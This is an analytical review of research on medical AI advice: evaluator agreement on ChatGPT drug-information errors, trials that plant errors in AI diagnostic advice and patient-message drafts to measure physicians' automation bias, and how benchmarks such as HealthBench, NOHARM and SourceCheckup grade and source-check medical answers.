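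The researchers put 70 consecutive questions from 2023 to ChatGPT 3.5 in the original German. Each evaluator saw the chatbot's answer beside the service's answer, unlabeled and in random order, and said whether either contained factual errors.

| Evaluator | Chatbot answers flagged as wrong | Service's answers flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resident, 1 year | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Resident, 4 years | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
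| Specialist in clinical pharmacology, 23 years | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

All three reviewers found far more errors in the chatbot's answers than in the service's, and each preferred the service's answer in at least 68 of the 70 cases. They agreed much less about where the errors were, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of only 0.49. The resident with four years of experience accepted at least 16 chatbot answers in which the specialist found an error.

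Krichevsky and colleagues say that the number of errors found reflected the evaluators' expertise. The specialist found the most, but the newest physician, who was also training in clinical toxicology, found more than the one with four years of experience. Clinical toxicology is closer to the subject of the questions than general internal medicine is, so training in the relevant field may matter more than years of practice. With one person at each level, though, the difference could equally come from how strict each of them was. The specialist also flagged the most answers from the service.

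Some of the chatbot's errors would be obvious to most physicians. It described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. It also misidentified tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative and warned about combining it with an opioid. A physician who believed this might withhold a combination that is usually safe. The worst errors in the service's own answers were omissions, such as failing to mention that taking potassium with the blood-pressure drug ramipril can raise potassium to a dangerous level.

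The evaluators could compare the chatbot's answer with one that a senior physician had approved, so a contradiction between the two pointed to a possible error. A physician using a chatbot would not have this help, and the people who sent in the questions did so because they had no such answer. The service typically took 30 to 120 minutes to write an answer, and Krichevsky and colleagues think that finding and correcting a chatbot's errors could sometimes take longer.

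Although the answers were unlabelled, the evaluators identified the chatbot's when asked in at least 69 of the 70 cases, perhaps because they were more than twice as long. The evaluators also co-wrote the study, and may have looked harder for mistakes in answers they knew came from AI. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a Danish study by Helgestad and colleagues that found the opposite. Its evaluators, who were neither independent nor blinded, rated GPT-4's answers as good as or better than the physicians' in 48 of 49 cases.

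ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so the error counts are weak evidence about current models. The disagreement among the evaluators is harder to dismiss, because these physicians read the same text. Nobody independently established which of the 70 chatbot answers were wrong, and some evaluators counted omissions as errors. Some of the specialist's 39 objections may therefore be false alarms, and the resident's count of 23 may be closer to the true number of errors than it appears.

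## Physicians reviewing advice with planted errors

When researchers plant errors themselves, they know where each one is and can see who catches it, which avoids the uncertainty in Krichevsky and colleagues' error counts. Two randomised trials in Pakistan planted errors in diagnoses, and an American simulation planted them in replies to patients.

### A trial with 44 trained physicians

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his team at Lahore University of Management Sciences recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included practice in critically evaluating the models' output. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases. They could consult ordinary medical references and advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the physicians got GPT-4o's advice unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the advice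 on three of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received marked the answers. *NEJM AI* published the trial, and the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives these results:

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
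| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw and adjusted gaps support the same conclusion. The raw gap is one group's average minus the other's. The adjusted gap comes from a statistical model that tries to compare similar physicians on the same cases, and it can be larger if the group with flawed advice happened to be stronger. For example, if those physicians would have averaged 87.3% with unchanged advice, 2.4 points more than the other group, the errors would have lowered their average by 14.0 points, not 11.6. An imbalance of that size would not be surprising, because the spread of the scores implies that chance alone could easily move the raw gap by 3 points.

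The published "diagnostic reasoning" score depends more heavily on getting the final diagnosis right than its name suggests. Physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested next steps. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the best final diagnosis earned 18 points and most other items earned one each. If a physician gave one finding for and one against each diagnosis, the final diagnosis would account for 18 of 30 points. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave it only 2 points, or 2 of 23 by the same count.

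### What would expose an error

The researchers meant the errors to be subtle but clinically important, and recognisable to a trained doctor. As an invented example, suppose a 58-year-old man has sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is 172/94 in the right arm and 128/80 in the left. The AI advises treating him for a heart attack with blood thinners, citing his age, chest pain and high blood pressure.

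Everything the advice cites is true, but a heart attack does not readily explain the difference between the two arms. That difference points to a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, and blood thinners could make the bleeding fatal. A physician who rereads the advice will find only reasons to agree with it. To find the error, the physician has to check the case again for findings that the diagnosis does not explain.

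The trial's answer form prompted the physicians to make this check by having them list findings against each diagnosis. Most clinics provide no such prompt. If physicians missed errors even with the form, they might miss more without it.

### How many errors did they catch?

The averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases would be twice as large. For the most likely diagnosis, it would be 29 percentage points using the raw gap, or 37 using the adjusted one. If physicians would normally score 90.5% on those cases, the ones given flawed advice would have scored between 54% and 62%, which suggests they reached the right diagnosis in more than half of the flawed cases.

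Some physicians avoided the planted errors by not reading ChatGPT's advice, which is different from detecting them. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the other 30% ignored it throughout, the gap between the groups would be about 41 to 52 points among those who consulted it.

The preprint concludes that wrong advice degraded performance by inducing automation bias. The design does not fully support this conclusion, because the comparison group had GPT-4o's unaltered advice. A physician who recognises wrong advice and ignores it still lacks the help that good advice would have given, which can be large. In an earlier trial by the same team, 58 physicians averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources, according to LUMS, the university in Lahore.

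Applying the same doubling to the newer trial gives a reasoning score of roughly 57% to 62% on the flawed cases. This is higher than the 43% from the earlier trial, although different cases and marking may explain the gap. Physicians clearly did worse with flawed advice than with correct advice, but it is uncertain whether they would have done better with no AI. A third group of physicians without GPT-4o would have settled this, as the cases without alerts did in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment.

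The trial also cannot show how much the 20-hour course helped, because everyone took it. The course did not remove the danger, but untrained physicians might have done worse. To measure its effect, researchers would need to assign some physicians to the course at random, then give every physician the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

### A traffic light for the advice

In a follow-up trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether a warning signal could help (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, preprint, June 2026). 72 physicians with AI training each diagnosed six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the advice on three of the cases was wrong for everyone.

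One group saw only the advice. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on medical benchmarks, along with an accuracy rating and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The rating was the average from three language models. The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva names them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The last of these is the model behind the advice, so only two of the three planned raters were different models. The light followed these rules:

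| Average confidence of the three models | Light |
|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy | Red |
| Above it, but below 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90%. Confidence ratings of 95, 90 and 70 average 85, which gives a red light. Ratings of 100, 100 and 75 average almost 92, which gives an orange light despite the one low rating. A green light requires a rating of 100 from all three models, so much of the correct advice may have come with an orange light.

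A red light meant the advice might be wrong, but it didn't give the right diagnosis, so a physician who gained points on a flawed case still had to work out the diagnosis or look it up. Physicians probably used the light to decide where to focus their effort, and did the checking themselves.

The physicians may also have checked less when the light was reassuring. This would not have made them less accurate when the advice was sound, so it might not be visible in the overall score. Better checking and misplaced trust could both have occurred, and they can be told apart only in cases where the light was wrong.

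Lyell and colleagues' results give a rough idea of what would happen then. Their students caught 51% of errors without alerts, 92% with correct alerts and 22% with misleading ones. If a warning light had similar effects and turned red for a share s of the errors, physicians would catch:

0.92s + 0.22(1 − s)

A coloured light that flags 90% of errors would raise the detection rate from 51% to 85%, while one that flags only 20% would lower it to 36%. The light would lower the detection rate if it flagged fewer than about 41% of errors. The same trade-off applies to any signal that people rely on, although physicians differ from medical students and drug alerts differ from coloured lights.

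Planted errors probably make the light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. The researchers wrote the mistakes into ChatGPT's advice themselves, and models may easily detect a mistake that no model would have made. A real mistake by ChatGPT-5.1 would have been produced by GPT-5.1, which is also one of the raters and may miss it. The other two raters might make the same mistake, since Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same errors.

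The benchmark figure is another problem, because half of the advice in the trial was wrong and a physician who took a high benchmark score at face value would have expected far fewer errors. Everyone shown the traffic light also saw this figure, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. If all of the 7.6-point gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those would be about 15 points, roughly half of the adjusted 28-point drop that errors caused on flawed cases in the first trial. But the lower end of the confidence interval would put the gain at less than 3 points. The registration lists the effect of each colour as a secondary question, and Qazi and colleagues plan to release the participant data when a journal publishes the trial. Results for each case would show whether physicians did worse when the light was wrong, provided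 it was wrong often enough to tell.

### Replies drafted for patients

The physicians in Pakistan knew they had to make a diagnosis. In everyday work, AI advice often arrives as finished text that the physician only has to approve. Many hospitals have websites where patients can write to their doctors, and some now use language models to draft the replies.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians review such drafts, in a simulation described in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 drafts and could edit them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors:

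| Error in the draft | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| A misspelled medicine name | Reading the draft closely |
| Out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowing or looking up the current guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Rereading the patient's message |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | Rereading the patient's message |

For each of the four errors, at least 13 of the 20 physicians failed to correct it. On average, a physician missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician addressed all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited.

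For each draft, 7 to 9 physicians changed nothing, but 13 to 15 left the error in place. So between 4 and 8 physicians edited the draft and still missed the error. A hospital that treats edits as a sign of careful review would count these physicians as careful.

The failure to recognize the child's ketoacidosis was one of the hardest errors to catch, and only five physicians flagged it. The message described textbook signs of the condition, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Both illnesses can cause vomiting and stomach pain, but a child with ketoacidosis is typically very thirsty and urinates a lot, whereas a child with a stomach virus usually urinates less as dehydration sets in. Everything the draft said about stomach viruses may have been true, so physicians could catch the error only by comparing the draft with the message. The draft should have recommended an urgent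 blood sugar test.

Even so, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them and 15 considered them safe to use. Nineteen had also sent at least one faulty reply, so at least 14 considered the drafts safe even though they had sent a faulty reply themselves.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less alert. This is plausible, but the simulation didn't vary the share of faulty drafts, so it can't show that reduced alertness caused the missed errors. It also had no group that answered the messages without drafts, and some physicians might have taken the child's illness for a stomach bug on their own. But a physician writing without a draft would not have had the misspelled medicine name to correct.

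More than 100 health systems already use AI to help with clinicians' messages, according to Medical Economics. Physicians seem more selective in live use than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. A physician in a pilot can ignore a bad draft and write a reply from scratch, often to a patient they know. But a draft can need editing without containing errors, and the pilots do not show how many errors got through.

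### What proper editing costs

AI-drafted replies to patients are meant to save time, but checking them carefully takes time. A New York University study found that the drafts cut response times by about 20 seconds, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Those figures imply that a reply normally takes a little under five minutes. Looking up one test result in the patient's record could use up the 20 seconds saved.

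*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much editing draft replies to patient messages would need. The researchers, at Dartmouth College, started from 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinicians' replies at a rural American health system. They kept about 144,000 pairs for training models and tested the drafts on sets of only 100 to 300 messages.

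A program compared each draft with a clinician's reply and found the content that matched. Precision is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The score combines them:

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a clinician wants to make four points, and a draft makes ten, two of which match. Precision is 0.2, recall is 0.5, and the score is about 0.29. The clinician has to delete eight points and add two.

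The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what clinicians' replies usually cover, scored 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues describe as a 26% reduction in edits. But the score compares editing the draft with deleting all of it and writing the whole reply, which takes more edits than writing the reply on a blank page.

Gemini's drafts had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. For a reply with 100 units of content, such a draft would contain about 215 units, of which 43 match. The clinician would write 57 units instead of 100, but would also have to read and remove 172. The draft saves effort only if removing a unit takes less than a quarter of the work of writing one (43 / 172), and removal may be slow because the clinician has to decide what to delete.

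Most of these deletions may not be corrections. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was only 0.24. Competent clinicians answer the same message in different ways, and in practice they might leave many harmless extra sentences in a draft. The score therefore measures how far a draft is from what one clinician would have written, not how many errors it contains.

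Models seldom asked questions, which is an important weakness. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%. Small models without special training or instructions did so in 2% and 5% of their drafts. They offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of replies for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and felt constantly nauseated. The AI's draft suggested that the drug might require a change in diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

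A reader inclined to approve could easily have accepted the advice about diet, since nothing in it sounds wrong. Training a small model on the themes of good replies raised the rate at which it asked about symptoms to 29%. This could prevent some omissions before a physician has to notice them, although a model that asks more often may still not ask the right question.

Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the study, thinks that editing 75% of a draft may take a clinician longer than writing the reply. He guesses that drafts help substantially only when less than 30% of the text needs editing. By the strict matching above, a clinician would have to remove about 80% of a typical Gemini draft. But Burdick's colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on short messages. Dartmouth says that the team hasn't yet measured how long editing takes, so it isn't clear how often it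 takes longer than writing a reply.

A busy physician saves the most time by sending a draft unchanged, so a hospital that judges drafts by the time they save may reward the reviews that miss the most errors.

### Did the skin-image physicians resist better?

In Xu and colleagues' skin-image experiment, wrong AI diagnoses barely changed physicians' accuracy, whereas Qazi's team found large drops in accuracy. Part of the difference arises because Xu and colleagues compared physicians' answers before and after they saw wrong advice, while Qazi's team compared physicians who saw some wrong advice with others who saw none of the planted errors.

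The skin-image results look much less reassuring when measured by the difference in physicians' accuracy between right and wrong advice. With the AI's help, those physicians put the right disease first about 33% of the time, and the AI was right in 79% of cases. If they were right 11.5% of the time when the AI was wrong, they must have been right about 39% of the time when it was right ((33 − 0.21 × 11.5) / 0.79). The difference is then about 27 points, close to the 29 to 37 points estimated for the flawed cases in Pakistan, so the skin-image physicians may not have been any harder to mislead.

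Baseline skill explains much of the remaining difference. The physicians who judged skin images would have gotten few right even without the errors. The written cases included more information, such as laboratory results, and most physicians who received sound advice diagnosed them correctly. Errors in advice can cause a larger measurable drop in accuracy when people would otherwise do well.

Wrong AI suggestions greatly reduced radiologists' accuracy in a study of mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues, as described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings of how suspicious each image looked, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8%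 when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a great deal, but even experts working in their own field rated more than half the images incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

The advice also took a different form. The skin-image physicians had to enter a diagnosis themselves, whereas the drafts in Biro and colleagues' simulation were complete replies that would be sent as written unless the physician changed them. Physicians in the simulation also saw the draft from the start, which Columbia DBMI links to greater deference.

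Time pressure could also have contributed, but none of these studies varied it. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, which is longer than many real appointments, but they had to read the case and fill in a detailed form in that time. Someone answering messages between appointments may have much less. Giving the same cases to two groups with different time limits would measure the effect of time pressure.

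### Small samples and invented errors

Thirteen of only 20 physicians missing an error is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 82%. Recruiting more physicians would narrow this range but wouldn't make the errors more representative. Each of the two trials in Pakistan used only three flawed cases, and the simulation used only four faulty drafts. Replacing the error about the child's ketoacidosis with a more obvious one could have changed the simulation's results considerably.

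Planted errors are also probably more common than errors in ordinary use. Half of the advice was wrong in the flawed arm of the first trial and in both arms of the second, and four of the 18 drafts in the simulation contained errors. Physicians may well be less alert when only one draft in 200 contains an error. But in ordinary practice they can examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, and they know that a mistake could hurt someone.

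Evidence from real consultations is more encouraging but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. To check whether physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared the notes of physicians who had its help with the notes of those who did not. They found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that physicians do not adopt AI assessments wholesale in practice. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway, and the comparison cannot show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

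## Scoring medical answers with physicians, model graders and source checks

Researchers don't plant the errors in ordinary AI advice, so they need a way to grade the answers to find out how often they are bad. Wu and colleagues note that physicians reading answers one by one cannot keep pace with new models. Instead, physicians can write the criteria for a good answer in advance and have a language model do the grading, or a program can check whether an answer's sources support it.

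### How HealthBench marks an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and was developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote rubrics for the conversations. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some number of points. An answer gains points for including content that a good answer should have and loses points for including content it should avoid. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

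*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The median overview had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether each overview met its criteria, taking one criterion at a time.

In an invented example, a parent tells a chatbot that their two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. The chatbot answers that most fevers come from viruses and that the parent should keep feeding the baby as usual, watch for a rash or trouble breathing, and see a doctor if the fever lasts three days.

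| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby this young with a fever needs emergency care now | +10 | No | 0 |
| Names warning signs such as trouble breathing | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Advises normal feeding | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Suggests waiting at home to see whether the fever passes | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The answer earns 2 of the 20 available points, or 10%. If the physician had not thought to add the last criterion, the same dangerous answer would have scored 50%.

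A total score can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose the rubric also gave 2 points for each of five minor comfort measures, and the answer mentioned all of them. The answer would then score 12 out of 30, or 40%, even though it still told the parent to wait. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context.

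### Criticism of the rubrics

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) object in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* that HealthBench penalises unsafe content only if a physician thought to list it, though there are almost endless ways to give bad advice. The objection is strongest when an answer covers everything it should but adds something harmful. When bad advice replaces good advice, as with the baby's fever, the answer at least loses points for omitting the good advice.

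*GAPS* (2025) criticises the way physicians assign points to criteria by hand, without stating why one criterion counts for more than another or formally linking the points to medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates its criteria from clinical guidelines, so a reader can trace each one to its evidence. This works best where a guideline exists, but many patient questions involve several illnesses at once or are not covered by any guideline.

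Rubrics may also need to change between countries. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapted 80 HealthBench cases for Japan. A language model drafted criteria, one physician selected and edited them, and other physicians reviewed the result. Two reviewers both approved 93.6% of the criteria and agreed on 93.7%, yet their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was close to zero because reviewers who approve nearly everything would often agree by chance. The researchers sensibly treat the high approval rate as a sign that the edited criteria were sound, without claiming that it shows independent agreement. The approval rate also doesn't measure the quality of the model's drafts, since the reviewers saw only the edited criteria.

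### How closely a model grader matches physicians

To test the grader, HealthBench includes 60,896 grades from physicians on 29,511 model answers, about two per answer. The physicians used 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on a sample of 3,000 answers and measured a macro-F1 of 0.707, almost the same as the 0.709 OpenAI reported.

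Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "met" and one for "not met". Each combines precision and recall in the same way as the score for drafts of patient messages. Suppose a physician marks 70 criteria as met and 30 as not met, and the grader agrees on 58 of the 70 and 18 of the 30. They disagree on 24 of the 100 verdicts. The F1 is 0.83 for "met" and 0.60 for "not met", so the macro-F1 is about 0.71. A grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with the physician on 70 verdicts, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.41.

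Some of the disagreement between model graders and physicians arises because physicians disagree with each other. If two physicians gave opposite verdicts on a quarter of the answers, even an ideal grader could match at most 87.5% of their grades. A macro-F1 of 0.71 is therefore hard to interpret without the same score for one physician against another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines this disagreement among physicians.

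In NOHARM, a benchmark from Wu and colleagues, a model grader picks out the actions that an answer recommends and matches them to a list, and then a second model reviews the matches. On 1,410 verdicts, the grader's agreement with three physicians averaged a kappa of 0.804, compared with 0.784 between the physicians. Replacing the second model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed the result.

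Model graders seem to do worse without a rubric. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared a grader that used a rubric with one that judged answers without it. The rubric grader's scores correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, and the other grader's at 0.26. *LiveMedBench* calls the first correlation strong, but it accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the physicians' scores (0.54²). The reported significance levels imply about 50 cases, so the gap between the two graders is also uncertain. The gap is consistent with a result in chemistry, where a GPT-4 grader with only general instructions preferred a synthesis plan that was missing a nitrogen.

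Model graders can also disagree with one another. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used three small open models to judge whether answers about mental health told patients to manage at home, see someone, or get tests or specialist care. Agreement between the graders was low, with an average kappa of 0.118. On the same answers, one grader's labels showed that patients who wrote vaguely were told to seek care more often than those who gave details. Another grader's labels showed the opposite, and both results were statistically significant. No physician labelled these answers, so it is unclear which grader was more accurate.

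These models were much weaker than NOHARM's graders, so the low kappa is weak evidence about the best current ones. It does show that a result that is statistically significant with one grader may not be with another. Liu and colleagues recommend using several graders and publishing how well they agree.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a panel of models that made 99,715 judgements on 2,849 answers, about 35 for each. It cites a study by Nasser in which model judges showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (an alpha of about 0.04), although each model was consistent with itself. This can happen when some models are stricter than others. Averaging over a panel helps with differences in strictness, but not with mistakes that the models share.

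### Rating each action for harm

NOHARM lists actions a physician could take for a particular patient. Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which primary care physicians wrote to specialists for advice. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details to protect the patients. Eight language models suggested 17,278 good and bad actions for these cases. A physician, with help from models, condensed them to 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

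The ratings run from 1 to 9. A physician should recommend an action rated 7 or more, and leaving it out could cause mild harm at 7, moderate harm at 8 and severe harm at 9. Recommending an action could cause mild harm if it is rated 3, moderate harm at 2 and severe harm at 1. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain.

The three physicians' ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This is a loose measure of agreement, because it counts ratings of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement even though one physician expects mild harm and another severe harm. Wu and colleagues allowed for this by counting harm as severe only when all three physicians rated it severe. That makes the severe-harm rates conservative, although the grader's strictness about implied actions raises them.

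A severe error has 24 times the weight of a mild one in the overall score, and a moderate error has eight times. Suppose a case calls for one action whose omission could cause severe harm, two with moderate weight and four with mild weight. An answer that leaves out only the first covers six of the seven actions, or 86%, but earns only 20 of the 44 weighted points, or 45%. The weighting therefore keeps minor tips from making up for a dangerous omission. However, Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they gave stable rankings of the models, so they don't reflect patient harm any more directly than HealthBench's points do.

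For comparison, Wu and colleagues calculated that a physician who did nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of the AI systems had. The rates for the main systems ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%.

Doing nothing can harm only by omission, so the specialists must have considered at least one action essential in 37 of the 100 cases. If omissions accounted for four-fifths of the worst system's severe cases, that system missed something essential in about 20 of those 37. The estimate is rough because the published share of omissions covers all the systems together, but it shows how much an overall rate can understate the risk to patients who most need the right advice.

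Harmful recommendations were rarer but could be hard to recognise. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended going ahead with a slower infusion, preventive medicines and checks every 15 minutes. Gemini's plan could look careful and considerate of her wishes to a non-specialist, but a specialist would know that the guidance is to stop the drug after a reaction this severe.

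Wu and colleagues also made ten versions of each case with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on these versions. A physician who gets a good answer about one patient therefore can't assume an equally good answer about a similar patient with a longer record.

### Which systems are safest?

On NOHARM, tools that search medical literature before answering did better than general-purpose models. But in a *Nature Medicine* study described in AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*, general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed two clinical tools, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, on tests that included 500 exam questions and 500 clinical scenarios. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and serious errors in method.

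OpenEvidence has a commercial interest in the result, but the two studies also tested different skills. Exam questions have one right answer, whereas NOHARM penalises gaps in a whole plan. Wu and colleagues used general-purpose models to suggest the actions and do the grading, which could have favoured similar models. The clinical tools still scored higher, so this bias is unlikely to explain their lead. A hospital choosing a tool would learn more from a test that resembles how it would use one than from either ranking.

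### Could physicians improve the advice?

Wu and colleagues' trial with 101 physicians offers some evidence on whether a physician can add to a model's advice. Each physician wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they chose. Even with AI, they scored below many AI systems working alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with GPT-5.4 per case, and those who sent more messages did no better.

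The physicians knew things that GPT-5.4's answers left out. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added every GPT-5.4 recommendation to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The combined plans would also have included GPT-5.4's harmful suggestions, but the gains from filling gaps outweighed those errors.

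Physicians may have scored lower partly because of how they write. A physician who always tells patients when to come back may not write it down, and the strict grader would count that as an omission. This would put physicians at a disadvantage against models that spell everything out, even if the patients received the same care.

### Physicians reading answers to patients' questions

Draelos and colleagues collected 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as "How do you treat hypothermia?", covering internal medicine, women's health and children's health. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they put each question to four free chatbots with no further instructions. One physician per question then judged each of the four answers acceptable or problematic, without a rubric and without knowing which chatbot had written it.

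An answer counted as problematic if it fell below what a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write. The physician could also label an answer unsafe, meaning that someone who followed it could be harmed. The share of problematic answers was 21.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27.5% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% for GPT-4o and 43.2% for Llama (mostly version 3.1). Claude had the lowest share of unsafe answers, at 5.0%, and GPT-4o the highest, at 13.5%.

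The most common fault was failing to ask an important question. When someone asked what to do about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o answered as if the object were certainly a penny. If it was a button battery, the child would need an emergency procedure to remove it. Several answers recommended water for constipated or congested children without asking their age. This is good advice for older children, but water can be fatal to young babies.

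A physician who reads freely can object to something that no rubric writer anticipated, which is the main advantage over HealthBench. But the result depends on that physician. Only one physician judged each answer, so agreement can't be measured, and a strict physician would have marked down all four chatbots on the same questions. Draelos and colleagues also had no answers from physicians for comparison. They expect physicians to give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, partly because physicians know their patients, but acknowledge that nobody knows the rate.

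The ratings also show what a patient might gain by asking several chatbots. All four gave acceptable answers to 80 questions and problematic answers to nine, including "How can I stop heart palpitations?" and "What should you do when you're pregnant and you bleed?". If the chatbots had failed independently, all four would have failed on only about two questions. So they shared some weaknesses, though some of the overlap may come from having the same physician rate all four answers. On the other 133 questions, at least one chatbot gave an acceptable answer and at least one gave a problematic answer, so a patient comparing them would still have to work out which answers were acceptable.

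All these models are now old, and the questions were short and gave no context. Newer chatbots probably do better, especially if they ask follow-up questions, but we can't tell from these percentages by how much.

### Do the sources support the answer?

Another method checks whether an answer's sources support it, rather than whether the answer is good. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran an early large study, *ExpertQA*, in which 484 people from 32 fields judged answers to questions they had written themselves. The participants had formal training and at least three years' work in their field. For each sentence of an answer, they marked whether it was correct, whether the cited source supported it and whether the source was reliable.

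About 35% of the medical claims lacked full support, and about 51% cited sources that the participants did not rate as reliable, including some they called "somewhat reliable". The systems mostly ran on GPT-4. The version without web access had to produce web addresses from memory, and its citations were among the worst. It cited plausible sites, such as the US National Institutes of Health, but the pages usually had nothing to do with the claim. Participants still called 87% to 89% of its answers useful, compared with 73% to 80% for systems that searched first.

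Automatic checkers were not good enough to replace these experts. Malaviya and colleagues found that when a program labeled a claim as supported, it was usually right, but it missed many claims that the experts considered supported.

### SourceCheckup

A team at Stanford, not the one behind NOHARM, built a better checker from GPT-4. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, called it SourceCheckup. It works in four steps:

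1. GPT-4 writes a question from a page on the Mayo Clinic website, the physicians' reference UpToDate or the Reddit forum AskDocs.
2. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate statements, and a program downloads the sources.
4. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source. A statement counts as supported if at least one source backs it.

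For example, a sentence giving the rate of a disease as 28.4% in men and 1.2% in women becomes two statements, because a source might support only one of them. The preprint reports these results for 1,200 questions:

| Model | Links that work | Statements with support | Answers with every statement supported |
|---|---|---|---|
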